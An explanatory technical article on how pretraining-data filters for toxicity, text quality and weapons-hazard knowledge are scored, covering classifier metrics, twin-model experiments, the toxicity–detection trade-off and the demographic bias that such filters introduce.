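# Classifier accuracy and model behavior in toxicity, quality and weapons-hazard filtering

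## How a training-data filter is scored, on documents and on the trained model

Large language models get most of their knowledge from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text called a corpus. This produces a base model. Developers then use post-training, which is further training or steering, to shape how the model responds to people. A pretraining corpus can hold hundreds of millions of documents, including web pages, books, forum threads and scientific papers. No one could read them all, so developers use software to choose which ones the model trains on. They have used such filters for years to remove obscenity and badly written pages. More recently, some have also tried to remove text that could help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

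A developer can check a filter in two ways. One is to run it on correctly labeled documents and count its mistakes, which gives a document-level score. The other is to train a model on the text the filter kept and test that model, which gives a model-level outcome. The first check takes much less compute, but a filter with a better document-level score may not produce a better model. In toxicity filtering, for example, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) found in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* that models trained without toxic text wrote less of it but were also worse at recognizing it.

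### Classifiers and thresholds

A document classifier gives each document a score, usually between 0 and 1, for how strongly it seems to belong to a target class. The developer picks a threshold, and the filter removes every document on the wrong side of it. Longpre and colleagues tried five thresholds for toxicity, from 0.95, which removes only the most blatant documents, down to 0.3, which also removes many doubtful ones.

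A toxicity filter removes documents that score as rude, insulting, profane or threatening. A hazard filter removes documents that score as useful for making weapons. For a quality filter, the developer chooses a reference set of texts to treat as good examples, trains a classifier to recognize similar text, and keeps the documents that match. OpenAI's reference set for GPT-3 was Wikipedia, books and a collection of web pages called WebText, while Meta's for LLaMA was pages that Wikipedia articles cite. Researchers sometimes also run an inverse filter, which removes the documents that an ordinary filter would most readily keep, to find out what they contribute.

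Any of these classifiers can mislabel a document. Longpre and colleagues state that "toxic" and "quality" in their experiments describe only how the classifier scored a document, which may differ from a human reader's judgment.

### Precision, recall, F1 and ROC-AUC

Suppose a developer has a set of labelled documents and wants to know how good a hazard filter is. Precision is the share of flagged documents that really are hazardous. Recall is the share of hazardous documents that the classifier flags. A classifier that flags everything has perfect recall and terrible precision, so people often combine the two into F1, their harmonic mean:

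F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. All three change with the threshold. ROC-AUC measures how well the classifier ranks documents, so it doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the probability that the classifier scores a random hazardous document above a random harmless one. Random scoring would give 0.5, and a value of 1 means that every hazardous document scores above every harmless one.

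Precision also depends on prevalence, the share of the corpus that belongs to the target class, so test results can be very misleading. Suppose an invented classifier has precision and recall of 0.96 on a balanced test set of 1,000 hazardous and 1,000 harmless documents. It wrongly flags 40 of the harmless documents, or 4%. With the same threshold and error rates, on a corpus of 1,000,000 documents of which 1,000 are hazardous, it would correctly flag 960 documents and wrongly flag 39,960, so its precision would be about 2.3%.

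| | Balanced test set | Corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous documents | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmless documents | 1,000 | 999,000 |
| Hazardous and removed | 960 | 960 |
| Hazardous and missed | 40 | 40 |
| Harmless and removed | 40 | 39,960 |
| Precision | 96% | 2.3% |
| Recall | 96% | 96% |
| F1 | 0.96 | 0.05 |

Nothing about the classifier has changed. It still catches 960 hazardous documents, but 4% of 999,000 is a very large number, and about 98 of every 100 documents it removes are harmless. In general, with recall r, false-positive rate f and prevalence p,

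precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

The developer would need to cut the false-positive rate about fortyfold, to about 0.1%, to reach even 50% precision in this corpus. Recall and ROC-AUC don't show this problem because neither depends on prevalence.

How much harm a filter with 2.3% precision does depends on which documents it wrongly removes. This filter has removed about 4% of the corpus. If the 39,960 false alarms are scattered across the corpus, a model trained on the remainder may lose almost nothing. But if the corpus holds 50,000 ordinary biology pages and most of the false alarms are among them, the filter has removed most of what the model could have learned about biology, at the same precision.

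The missed documents raise the same difficulty. Two filters could each miss 40 hazardous documents and have a recall of 96%. The first might miss 40 copies of one vague news story about a foiled plot, while the second misses 40 technical papers, each describing a different step of a process. If their false alarms also match, the filters get equal scores on every measure that counts errors at the chosen threshold. Yet a model trained on the first filter's output would see one story many times, while a model trained on the second's could learn 40 distinct things. (Developers usually remove duplicates before training, but rewritten versions of a story can survive that.) Only testing the second model would show how much it retained from 40 papers it saw once each.

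### Testing the filter on twin models

The cleanest way to measure a filter's effect on the trained model is to train two models with the same architecture and the same amount of text, one on the unfiltered corpus and one on the filtered corpus, then give both the same tests. If nothing else differs, any gap between their results is due to the filter, apart from the ordinary noise of training.

Filtering removes text, so keeping the two training sets the same size takes some care. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, a study of CBRN filtering at the AI company Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) drew the filtered dataset from a larger initial pool so that both models saw the same number of examples. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on 550 billion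 tokens (words or pieces of words) each. To reach that total, the filtered models made slightly more than one pass through the remaining text. For one filter, they also replaced the removed documents with others that contained suspicious keywords but that a classifier had cleared. This kept the share of scientific text about the same, since the filtered model might otherwise have done worse on biology questions just because it had seen less science.

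Longpre and colleagues, whose main experiments used models of 1.5 billion parameters, let the corpora shrink as text was filtered out. The smaller corpus may therefore account for some of the damage when a toxicity filter made a model worse, but it can't explain the gain when a quality filter improved one.

The tests given to the trained model depend on the filter. For toxicity, they measure two different abilities. Toxic generation is how often a model's continuations of a prompt are toxic. Toxicity detection is how well the model labels other people's text as toxic or not, which matters because platforms use models as moderators. Longpre and colleagues measured detection on three existing collections of labelled text, after giving every model the same additional training on each task so that systematic differences between models would come from pretraining. For a hazard filter, the tests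 mainly measure the model's knowledge.

### The Perspective API

The standard tool for measuring toxicity has been the Perspective API, an online service that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched in 2017. It gives short texts scores between 0 and 1. Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 241 papers that use or study the service and found 29 that used it to filter training data and 61 that used it to evaluate language models. Longpre and colleagues used it to filter training data and then to score the output of models trained on that data.

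Hartmann and colleagues report that Jigsaw normalized the scores against a dataset that was half toxic and half harmless. The prevalence of toxicity in a real corpus is different, so a score of 0.9 does not mean that 90% of such documents there are toxic. The service also scored only the first 501 characters of an input, a limit missing from its published documentation. Anyone filtering whole web pages therefore had to split them into pieces or accept a score based only on the opening lines.

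According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will remain active until December 31, 2026. Jigsaw stopped accepting new usage requests after February and offers no direct support for moving to a replacement. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective scores for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 datasets as a fixed reference. These preserve old measurements, but from January 2027 nobody outside Jigsaw will be able to score a new model's output with the service used on earlier models.

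### WMDP and MMLU

Researchers mostly test models on proxy knowledge, meaning harmless facts close to weapons knowledge, such as general facts about how virologists modify viruses. Testing a model directly on how to build a weapon would require someone to write down the answers. The usual proxy test is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP). According to *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025), it has 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology and 408 on chemistry, each with four options.

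With four options, guessing gets 25%, so that is the floor for a model that knows nothing, and researchers often count only the accuracy above it. Chen and colleagues used this formula:

relative score = (filtered accuracy − 25%) / (unfiltered accuracy − 25%)

Their unfiltered model answered 33.7% of the WMDP questions correctly, and their filtered model answered 30.8%. These scores are 8.7 and 5.8 points above the 25% expected from guessing. The ratio 5.8 / 8.7 is about 0.67, which they report as a 33% reduction. The figure is correct, but it represents a drop of 2.9 percentage points in a model that had little weapons-related knowledge to lose. O'Brien and colleagues trained until the public WMDP biology score reached 50%, which left more room to measure a drop.

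A model can also sometimes pick the right multiple-choice option from its wording, without knowing the fact. O'Brien and colleagues built a subset of questions that resist such shortcuts, and a second version in which the model has to complete a statement. Even with these changes, WMDP measures proxy knowledge. A low score is decent evidence that a model lacks the surrounding science, but weaker evidence about how much it could help someone trying to build a weapon.

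A filter that removed all biology would also lower a model's WMDP score, so researchers pair WMDP with a test of knowledge they want the model to keep. They usually use MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a large set of exam-style multiple-choice questions across many school and university subjects. Chen and colleagues looked especially closely at its biology and chemistry questions, because these are closest to the hazardous material and a filter that removed too much would lower scores on them first. They also measured perplexity, roughly how badly a model predicts a text, on ordinary prose and code.

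### Why document-level scores remain the usual measure

The main reason not to train a full-size unfiltered twin is money. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) puts the training run for the larger of two openly downloadable models at 2.1 million H100-hours (an H100 is a high-end AI chip). An unfiltered twin would cost about as much again. A twin also tests only one filter at one threshold, so comparing five thresholds means training five more models. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls the cost of training even two separately filtered versions of a frontier model prohibitive.

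Filtering takes little computation compared with training. O'Brien and colleagues filtered their whole corpus in about a day and a half on 80 H100s, or roughly 2,900 chip-hours, and the classifier stage used an estimated 0.83% of the computation that went into training the model. Scoring a classifier on a few thousand labelled documents takes much less still. So developers test many classifiers on documents but train models on data filtered by only a few of them. Chen and colleagues did this, and one of the three filters they used in pretraining slightly raised the model's score on weapons questions, even though it included the classifier with the best F1.

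Training two smaller models that differ only in whether their data was filtered is a sensible compromise, and most of the public evidence comes from such pairs. It is an open question whether a result at a few billion parameters holds for a model a hundred times larger.

### What developers disclose

Reports on released models include very little about how developers evaluated their filters. OpenAI states that it filtered harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", out of the pretraining data for gpt-oss by reusing the CBRN filters from GPT-4o. The model card's account of pretraining doesn't include the filters' precision, recall or thresholds, or the number of documents they removed.

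OpenAI did publish a limited model-level comparison. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, report that the company also roughly halved several biology-related datasets for gpt-oss, but not for o4-mini, a model with similar general ability. After training both models to stop refusing dangerous questions, the researchers found similar scores on biology tests and concluded that the cut had no substantial effect. However, the two models were developed separately and may differ in many other ways. The comparison also concerns the halving of biology data, so it provides little evidence of how well the CBRN filters worked.

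Anthropic's product documents are briefer. Its May 2025 system card for Claude 4 mentions "several data cleaning and filtering methods", including deduplication and classification, and its entry for Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, uses nearly the same sentence. The *Anthropic Transparency Report*, part of a December 2025 index from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, scores the company 0 on each of three questions about data processing: which methods it uses, what each is for, and how it implements them. The stated reason for withholding the purpose and implementation is that this information is proprietary. A researcher interviewed by Fortune (2025) gave a similar explanation for AI companies' secrecy in general and also cited concern over copyright.

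The newest of these documents, Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), describes removing duplicates, personal data, and sexual or otherwise unsuitable content from the corpus of the open-weight model Beam. It leaves "tailored proactive detection for individual harms" to future training runs, and its section on pretraining filters gives no error rates for the filters used.

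## Toxicity filters that reduce toxic output and weaken toxicity detection

Longpre and colleagues trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each to test how choices about pretraining data affect a model. They varied the text's age, sources or filtering and kept the rest of the setup the same. The toxicity runs suggest how much ability to detect toxicity a model loses for each reduction in toxic output.

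### How the experiment worked

Longpre and colleagues trained each model on one of two public corpora, C4 or the Pile. C4 is a cleaned-up 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. The original C4 excludes every page that contains a word from a public list of obscene words, but they used a version that keeps those pages and tested the word list as a separate filter. The Pile is an 825-gigabyte collection from 22 sources, including books, court filings, biomedical papers and code.

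For the main toxicity runs, they removed every document that the Perspective API scored above one of the five thresholds. On C4 they also tried an inverse filter, which removed documents scoring below 0.06. They list a single training length for models of this size, 88,064 steps of 4,096 512-token sequences, or about 185 billion tokens. So a model trained on a filtered corpus saw less varied text but trained for just as long.

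The researchers measured toxic generation by giving each model the opening of a text and sampling 25 continuations. The openings came from *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), a widely used collection of web snippets, some toxic and some harmless. Perspective scored the continuations, and those scoring 0.5 or more counted as toxic. A second set of prompts mentioned people's gender, race or religion.

Fine-tuning, the additional training before the detection tests, lasted 10,000 steps on each of the three labelled datasets. Social Bias Frames covers the offensive stereotypes that a text implies, DynaHate contains hate speech that people wrote to be difficult for classifiers, and Toxigen contains subtle hostility toward minority groups. The ROC-AUC scores here measure the trained model's performance, not the filter's.

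### The trade-off in numbers

The table gives results for C4, as average percentage changes from the model trained on the unfiltered corpus.

| Filter on C4 | Data kept | Toxicity detection | Toxic generation | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse, below 0.06 | 92% | +1.4% | +15.6% | +1.7% |
| None | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Above 0.95 | 98% | −0.7% | 0.0% | +0.2% |
| Above 0.9 | 95% | −0.9% | −9.0% | −0.7% |
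| Above 0.7 | 86% | −1.6% | −23.8% | −1.2% |
| Above 0.5 | 76% | −1.8% | −35.0% | −2.0% |
| Above 0.3 | 61% | −5.2% | −52.1% | −2.7% |
| Word list | 79% | −1.8% | −25.6% | – |

Filtering greatly reduces toxic output. At the strictest threshold, which removed 39% of the corpus's text, the chance that at least one of the 25 continuations was toxic fell from 41.8% to 19.8% with harmless prompts and from 84.6% to 55.0% with toxic prompts. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) had already reported that stronger filtering of C4 tended to reduce toxic output more.

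The loss of detection is smaller and very uneven. At threshold 0.3, ROC-AUC (where 100 is perfect) fell only from 91.1 to 90.2 on Toxigen, but from 84.2 to 75.6 on the fourth round of DynaHate. The DynaHate drop is well above the 5.2% average and would matter a lot to a developer who wanted a moderation model for difficult cases.

Stricter filters also lose more detection for each point of reduction in toxic generation. Going from no filter to a threshold of 0.7 reduced toxic generation by about 24% and detection by 1.6%. Going from 0.5 to 0.3 reduced generation by another 17 points and detection by a further 3.4 points. A threshold of 0.7 looks like a fairly good choice for someone who mostly cares about what the model writes. The Pile shows the same pattern with smaller effects. At a threshold of 0.3, generation fell by 31.1% and detection by 2.7%.

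Among the toxicity runs, the model trained with the inverse filter detected toxicity best on every dataset, and Longpre and colleagues recommend such filters to anyone who needs a model to do well on toxic material. That model also generated the most toxic output, so inverse filtering raised both abilities that standard toxicity filtering lowers.

The last column covers around 30 question-answering datasets unrelated to toxicity. The strictest filter reduced performance most on questions about web text (−4.4%) and Wikipedia (−3.8%), and had little effect on academic questions (−0.3%). Part of the reason may be that the filter also removed useful training text. Documents with high toxicity scores in C4 were about 2.5 times as long as the average document, and they scored higher for text quality than documents with low toxicity scores. A novel with swearing and sex scenes, for example, can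 contain a lot of well-edited prose. Some of the least toxic pages may also have been poor training text, which could help explain why the inverse filter improved question answering.

### Removing whole sources

Longpre and colleagues ran a related experiment without a toxicity classifier. They divided the Pile into nine kinds of source, such as books or legal documents. For each kind, they trained a model on the rest of the Pile. These are six of the nine results, again as percentage changes from the model trained on the full Pile.

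| Source removed | Data kept | Toxicity detection | Toxic generation | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 73% | −1.9% | −2.1% | −4.8% |
| Web pages linked from Reddit | 93% | −1.5% | −5.2% | −1.4% |
| Books | 93% | −1.3% | −6.2% | −2.7% |
| Wikipedia | 98% | −0.4% | +4.2% | −0.3% |
| Academic papers | 87% | 0.0% | −1.2% | +0.2% |
| Code and mathematics | 81% | +0.2% | +0.6% | −0.1% |

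Books and web pages contain the most text that Perspective scores as toxic, and removing them reduced both the model's toxic output and its ability to detect toxicity. Removing code, nearly a fifth of the corpus, had almost no effect on either. Removing books alone reduced question-answering performance as much as the strictest toxicity filter did on C4, although books were only 7% of the data.

The generation figures from these runs are less certain than those from the toxicity filters. Removing books lowered the average rate of toxic continuations on the prompts about gender, race and religion from 4.6% to 4.0%, but the 95% margins are 0.7 and 0.8 points. Common Crawl's removal reduced detection the most, while the removal of books reduced toxic output the most. These runs support the general idea that the same texts teach a model to write and to recognize toxic language, but they are weak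 evidence of how much each source contributes to either ability.

### Why production and recognition fall together

To predict the next line of a hostile forum thread, a language model needs some internal representation of what a slur is, who it targets and how people respond to it. Later training can use that representation to teach the model to label toxic comments. If a filter removes hostile threads, the model gets less practice at writing such lines, but it also sees fewer examples of how they differ from ordinary rudeness or banter.

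Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, tested this explanation more directly. They reran the last 4 billion tokens of pretraining for OLMo 1B, an open model whose corpus had already been through a toxicity filter. In some runs they replaced about 5% of that text with Reddit documents that had failed the filter. They trained three models for each method, with different samples of Reddit text.

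Adding only the harmless sentences from those documents didn't improve detection, so exposure to Reddit's style and topics isn't enough. Detection improved when the toxic sentences were included too, but this also produced the most toxic output. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) similarly found that adding posts from the forum 4chan to C4 made toxicity easier to detect in a model's internal activity.

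Wang and colleagues then tried to separate the two abilities. In ordinary pretraining, a model learns by reducing this loss over every token x in a document:

L = − Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here p is the probability that the model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. The researchers used a classifier to mark toxic tokens and left them out of the sum:

L = − Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁), summed only over tokens not marked as toxic

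The toxic words stay in the document, so the model still has to interpret an insult to predict the calm reply that follows, but it isn't trained to produce the insult. Models trained this way detected toxicity better than models trained normally on the same documents, and in the main experiment they did so without writing more toxic text. In a smaller experiment with up to 320 million toxic tokens, their output did become more toxic, but much less than with normal training.

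This narrows the explanation quite a bit. A model needs to read toxic text in order to recognize it, but it doesn't need to practise writing it. Deleting a document takes away both, so the trade-off comes from removing whole documents and isn't a fixed property of language models. (The evidence is from the final stretch of training on one small model, so it remains to be seen how well masking works over a whole pretraining run.)

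It also means that a more accurate classifier wouldn't solve the problem. The five thresholds in the C4 experiment use the same classifier and therefore share one ROC-AUC, yet the resulting models range from no change in toxic generation to a 52% drop. A classifier with perfect recall would remove every toxic document, leaving the model none to learn from, so it would probably weaken toxicity detection more despite its excellent document-level score.

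### Other possible explanations

Longpre and colleagues suggest that the smaller corpus may explain the question-answering results. It can't be the main reason for the loss of detection, though, which seems to depend much more on the kind of text removed than on the amount. Removing code cut the Pile by 19% and barely changed detection, while removing books cut it by 7% and lowered detection by 1.3%. The inverse filter on C4 removed more text than the 0.9 threshold did and improved detection. A quality filter that discarded over half of C4 also improved detection slightly.

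For question answering, lost data may explain a larger share of the damage. The average score declined steadily as the corpus shrank, but the experiment has no run that removed the same amount of text at random, which would have shown how much of the decline came from having less data.

The Perspective API both selected the documents to remove and scored the model's output for toxicity. If Perspective tends to miss veiled insults, the filter would leave them in the corpus, the model would learn to write them, and Perspective would miss them again in the output. The measured drop in toxic generation could then be larger than the real one.

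The word list is a useful check because it selects documents without Perspective. It kept about as much of C4 as the 0.5 threshold did and reduced detection by the same 1.8%. Toxic generation fell by 25.6% with the word list, compared with 35.0% with the threshold. The difference might reflect circular scoring, or Perspective might be better than a word list at finding toxic text. Either way, most of the reduction remains when the filter doesn't use Perspective. Wang and colleagues also selected text with a different classifier and scored output with Perspective, but the two are related. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), an audit of pretraining filters, reports that the classifier was trained on Jigsaw data.

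The detection results don't have this problem, since the labels in the three test collections don't come from the filter.

Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned every model on thousands of labelled examples before the detection test. If anything, this should have helped the filtered models catch up, so the remaining gap is fairly convincing evidence that something was missing from their pretraining. But the test doesn't show how large the gap would be if someone simply asked a model whether a comment is toxic, as many people now do. Longpre and colleagues suspect that results with and without fine-tuning are strongly correlated, but they didn't test this. Wang and colleagues left the model unchanged and used a simple classifier on its internal activity, and they also found that toxic text helped.

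Longpre and colleagues trained one model per setting because of the cost, so they couldn't measure how much results vary by chance between identical runs. The scores for the unfiltered C4 baseline hint at the size of this variation. On Social Bias Frames, the baseline scores 91.2 in the toxicity results and 93.1 in the quality results, and on the third round of DynaHate it scores 89.0 and 87.4. With the higher baseline, the inverse filter's two-point gain on Social Bias Frames shrinks to 0.1 points.

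The averages are much more reliable. Recalculating them against the other baseline changes the inverse filter's gain from 1.4% to 1.5%, and the loss at threshold 0.3 from 5.2% to 5.1%. Average detection also got worse with every stricter threshold on both corpora, which noise is unlikely to produce. It seems reasonable to trust the direction of the effect and the larger differences, and to ignore gaps of about a point on a single dataset.

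### Why Meta left toxic text in Llama 2's corpus

Longpre and colleagues suggest that developers should preserve a model's ability to detect toxicity during pretraining and reduce toxic output afterwards. Meta made roughly this choice for Llama 2. In *Llama 2* (July 2023), Touvron, Martin and colleagues say that the company excluded some sites with a lot of personal information but did no additional filtering. They wanted the model to be useful for more tasks, such as hate speech classification, and to avoid accidentally erasing demographic groups from the data. They also expected later safety training to need fewer examples.

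Meta measured how much toxic text it had left in. It used a classifier to score each line in a 10% sample of the English text, then averaged the line scores for each document. About 0.2% of documents scored 0.5 or higher. This probably understates how many documents contain something toxic, because one toxic line in a long document has little effect on the average.

The resulting base models were no better than their competitors on toxic generation. On Toxigen prompts, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 gave toxic continuations 21.3% of the time, compared with 23.0% for the first Llama of that size. At 13 billion parameters, Llama 2 was worse, at 26.1% compared with 23.1%. Touvron and colleagues speculate that the light filtering may be the cause, and warn that developers should add safety training before using the base models. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of filtering, because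 the models differ in many other ways.

Meta later dropped this policy. Wang and colleagues report that the company filtered toxic and sexual material from Llama 3's corpus in 2024 but did not disclose its exact criteria.

### What open models do now

Developers of documented open models still disagree about whether to use a toxicity classifier. *Apertus* (2025) describes a multilingual model with one of the clearest policies. Its developers trained a classifier for each of nine languages and removed the highest-scoring 5% of web documents in each. They exempted code, mathematics and two collections of educational pages, which they considered filtered already. They chose among versions of each classifier by document-level accuracy on a held-out set that was half toxic.

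A fixed 5% is a slightly odd rule because it removes the same share of each language's pages regardless of how many are toxic. For a rough sense of scale, the 0.9 threshold removed about 5% of C4 and lowered toxic generation by 9.0% and toxicity detection by 0.9%. The classifiers and models are different, so the effect on Apertus could be larger or smaller. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), an 8-terabyte dataset of openly licensed text, also includes toxicity filtering in its standard processing.

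Other developers rely mainly on web addresses and word lists:

- *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a blocklist for spam and adult sites, followed by checks on length, symbols and repetition. A toxicity classifier isn't among the steps it lists for web text.
- *FLUX* (2026) reports a blocklist of domains and three lists of bad words that may appear in an address. Together they removed about 0.34% of the data.
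- *From Data to Device* (2026), about a small German model, combines a blocklist with a limit on the proportion of bad words in a document, so a page with one stray obscenity stays in.

Olmo 3's developers also ran something closer to a model-level test. They sorted web text into 24 topics, including adult content, and trained many tiny models on different mixtures to find the proportions that gave the best results on tasks such as mathematics, code and question answering. This procedure wouldn't have shown whether less adult content made the models worse at recognizing harassment.

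*Safety Pretraining* (2025) goes furthest to catch as much unsafe text as possible. It rates text on five levels of risk with two kinds of classifier and keeps the higher score, which is a sensible way to get high recall. But the C4 results suggest that if a developer used such scores only to delete documents, the model would get worse at recognizing unsafe text.

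## How a toxicity classifier's errors reach the model and its evaluation

Toxicity classifiers wrongly flag text by or about certain groups of people more often than other text, so a filter that uses them removes more of that text. These false positives would do little harm if they were spread at random. A developer who evaluates the trained model with the same classifier may mistake the damage to the model for an improvement.

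The most detailed evidence on both problems comes from *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, for which Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind trained models on filtered versions of C4.

### What the classifier got right

Each model had 1.4 billion parameters and trained for 300,000 steps. One trained on the standard C4 dataset, which excludes pages containing words from the obscenity list. For the other three, the researchers also removed every document that Perspective scored above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05, which left 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents, respectively.

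These thresholds are well below the range of 0.7 to 0.9 that Welbl and colleagues give as advisable for content moderation. Only 0.6% of C4's documents scored 0.5 or more, so over 99% of the documents that the strictest filter removed had scores below 0.5. In the experiment by Longpre and colleagues, a threshold of 0.5 removed about a quarter of the text. The word list, the greater length of high-scoring documents and changes to Perspective between the studies may all contribute to the difference. The amount a threshold removes in one study is therefore a poor guide to how much it would remove in another.

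The table gives the probability that at least one of 25 continuations scored above 0.5 on Perspective.

| Training data | Toxic prompts | Harmless prompts | No prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard C4 | 0.87 | 0.44 | 0.16 |
| Filtered at 0.2 | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Filtered at 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Filtered at 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 |

Human raters also saw less toxicity. The researchers selected 300 continuations from each model and showed each one, with its prompt, to at least three people from a pool of 49. They deliberately included many high-scoring continuations, then weighted the results to correct for this. They did the same for models with other safeguards, such as an output filter. Across all these methods, a lower average Perspective score nearly always went with a lower average toxicity rating from humans. Perspective scores were therefore accurate about the direction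 of the effect and mostly accurate about which methods worked better.

### Where the filtered models got worse

Welbl and colleagues measured each model's average loss per token (lower is better) on held-out C4 documents and on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. For comparison, they also trained a smaller model on the standard C4.

| Model | C4 documents scoring below 0.1 | C4 documents scoring 0.5 or more | WikiText-103 |
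|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 1.4 billion parameters | 2.30 | 2.62 | 2.87 |
| Filtered at 0.2 | 2.33 | 3.16 | 2.93 |
| Filtered at 0.1 | 2.32 | 3.28 | 2.97 |
| Filtered at 0.05 | 2.47 | 3.52 | 3.14 |
| Standard, 417 million parameters | 2.55 | 2.91 | 3.19 |

The strictest filter raised the loss by 0.17 (7%) on the least toxic documents and by 0.90 (34%) on the most toxic. As a geometric average, the model therefore gave the correct next token about 84% of the probability it would otherwise have given on the least toxic documents, and about 41% on the most toxic. More than half of the increase in loss on toxic text appears with a filter threshold of 0.2, which makes sense because that filter already removes every document scoring 0.5 or more.

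The model trained on the most strictly filtered data had about the same overall loss on C4 as the unfiltered model with under a third of its parameters, and did slightly better on the least toxic text. On the most toxic text its loss was much higher, at 3.52 against 2.91. General weakness doesn't explain this gap, which seems to come from too little training on the kind of text that Perspective scores highly.

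Some of that text is harmless. The standard model predicted Wikipedia sentences about actresses and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. After filtering, the loss rose more for the sentences about actresses. It also rose more for sentences about minority ethnic groups than for those about European Americans. The rise was largest for sentences about Hispanic Americans, which the standard model had predicted better than those about European Americans (3.46 against 3.68).

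Filtering widened an existing gap in loss between dialects. Welbl and colleagues tested the models on tweets in African-American English and white-aligned English. The standard model already had a higher loss on the African-American English tweets (5.53 against 4.77), and filtering raised the loss more on those tweets than on the white-aligned ones. Perspective gave 27.9% of the African-American English tweets a toxicity score above 0.5, compared with 15.4% of the white-aligned tweets.

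Welbl and colleagues didn't count how many documents in the dialect each threshold removed, but *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) gives counts that allow a similar comparison for C4's word list. Their software identified 447,032 documents in African-American English in C4 without the list and 280,604 with it, a fall of 37%. C4 as a whole shrank by about 8%. But the software is unreliable. Speakers of the dialect found features of it in fewer than half of the documents they checked, and many of the rest were lists of search terms and artists' names.

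Some of the extra loss could also come from training on less varied text. This is unlikely to explain the Hispanic American result, since the standard model's loss on those sentences was relatively low. Training a model on a random 22% of C4 would have settled the question, but Welbl and colleagues did not do this.

Filtering also weakened toxicity detection, as it did in Longpre and colleagues' study. Welbl and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognize toxic comments from a model's internal activity. Its F1 was 0.78 with the standard model and 0.73 with the most strictly filtered one. This matters because some safeguards use such a classifier to steer a model toward less toxic output.

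### Why a small loss gap can hide a large bias

Loss is a convenient measure of bias because it needs no human raters, but it can miss even extreme bias. Welbl and colleagues prove this for test-time filtering, in which a system generates a new text if a classifier flags the finished one.

Suppose a model produces a document x with probability p(x). The system always accepts a document that the classifier passes and accepts a flagged one with a tiny probability ε. Write c(x) for the probability of acceptance, which is either 1 or ε. The filtered system then produces x with probability

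q(x) = p(x)c(x) / Z

where Z is the average probability of acceptance over everything the model might write. Z can't exceed 1 and c(x) can't be less than ε, so q(x) is at least εp(x). Taking logarithms and dividing by the number of tokens n gives

−(1/n) ln q(x) ≤ −(1/n) ln p(x) − (1/n) ln ε

The left side is the filtered system's loss per token, and the first term on the right is the original model's. Filtering can therefore raise the loss per token on any document by at most −(ln ε)/n.

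If the classifier flagged every document about an actress and ε were one in 100 million, the system would almost never write about actresses. But its loss on a 500-token document about an actress would rise by less than 0.04 per token, because the rejection adds −ln ε, or about 18.4, only once per document, and the loss is averaged over all the tokens.

Welbl and colleagues generated four texts at a time and kept the least toxic. They calculated that this raised the loss on text about each gender and ethnic group they tested by at most 0.09 to 0.13, depending on the group. By this argument, these small and fairly equal figures are weak evidence that the method treats the groups equally.

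The bound doesn't apply directly to a model trained on filtered data, but Welbl and colleagues connect the two cases with a thought experiment. If a model reproduced its training data perfectly, training a second model on its filtered output would be the same as training on the filtered original data. If the second model also learned perfectly, it would have the same small loss gap and severe bias as the filtered system. Real training is less exact, but a large gap is still good evidence of bias, and a small one doesn't rule it out. Counting how often a model writes about each group would be a useful additional test.

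### The same bias in a model detoxified after training

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found a similar bias without filtering any pretraining data. They took OpenAI's pretrained GPT-2 medium and tried four ways to make it less toxic. They trained it further on harmless comments, steered its internal activity with a toxicity classifier, combined its predictions with those of a smaller model trained on harmless text, or generated ten continuations and kept the least toxic.

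Steering GPT-2 with a classifier multiplied its perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, by 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". GPT-2's perplexity was originally about three times as high on African-American English as on white-aligned English. The method that used a second model raised that ratio to almost 400 at its strongest setting.

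The dialect comparison is better controlled than the one in the DeepMind study because the tweets came in pairs, with the same message in each dialect, so a difference in subject matter can't explain the gap. Crowdworkers also compared the four methods' continuations of 50 prompts in each dialect with those of the original GPT-2. All four methods reduced toxicity, but their continuations matched the prompt's topic, fluency and style less well when the prompt was in African-American English.

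Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the labelled comments that all four methods rely on. Crowdworkers who don't know African-American English often mislabel it as toxic. Many toxic comments attack minorities, so the names of those groups appear often in the toxic examples. A classifier trained on these labels can learn to treat the dialect or the name of a minority group as a sign of toxicity.

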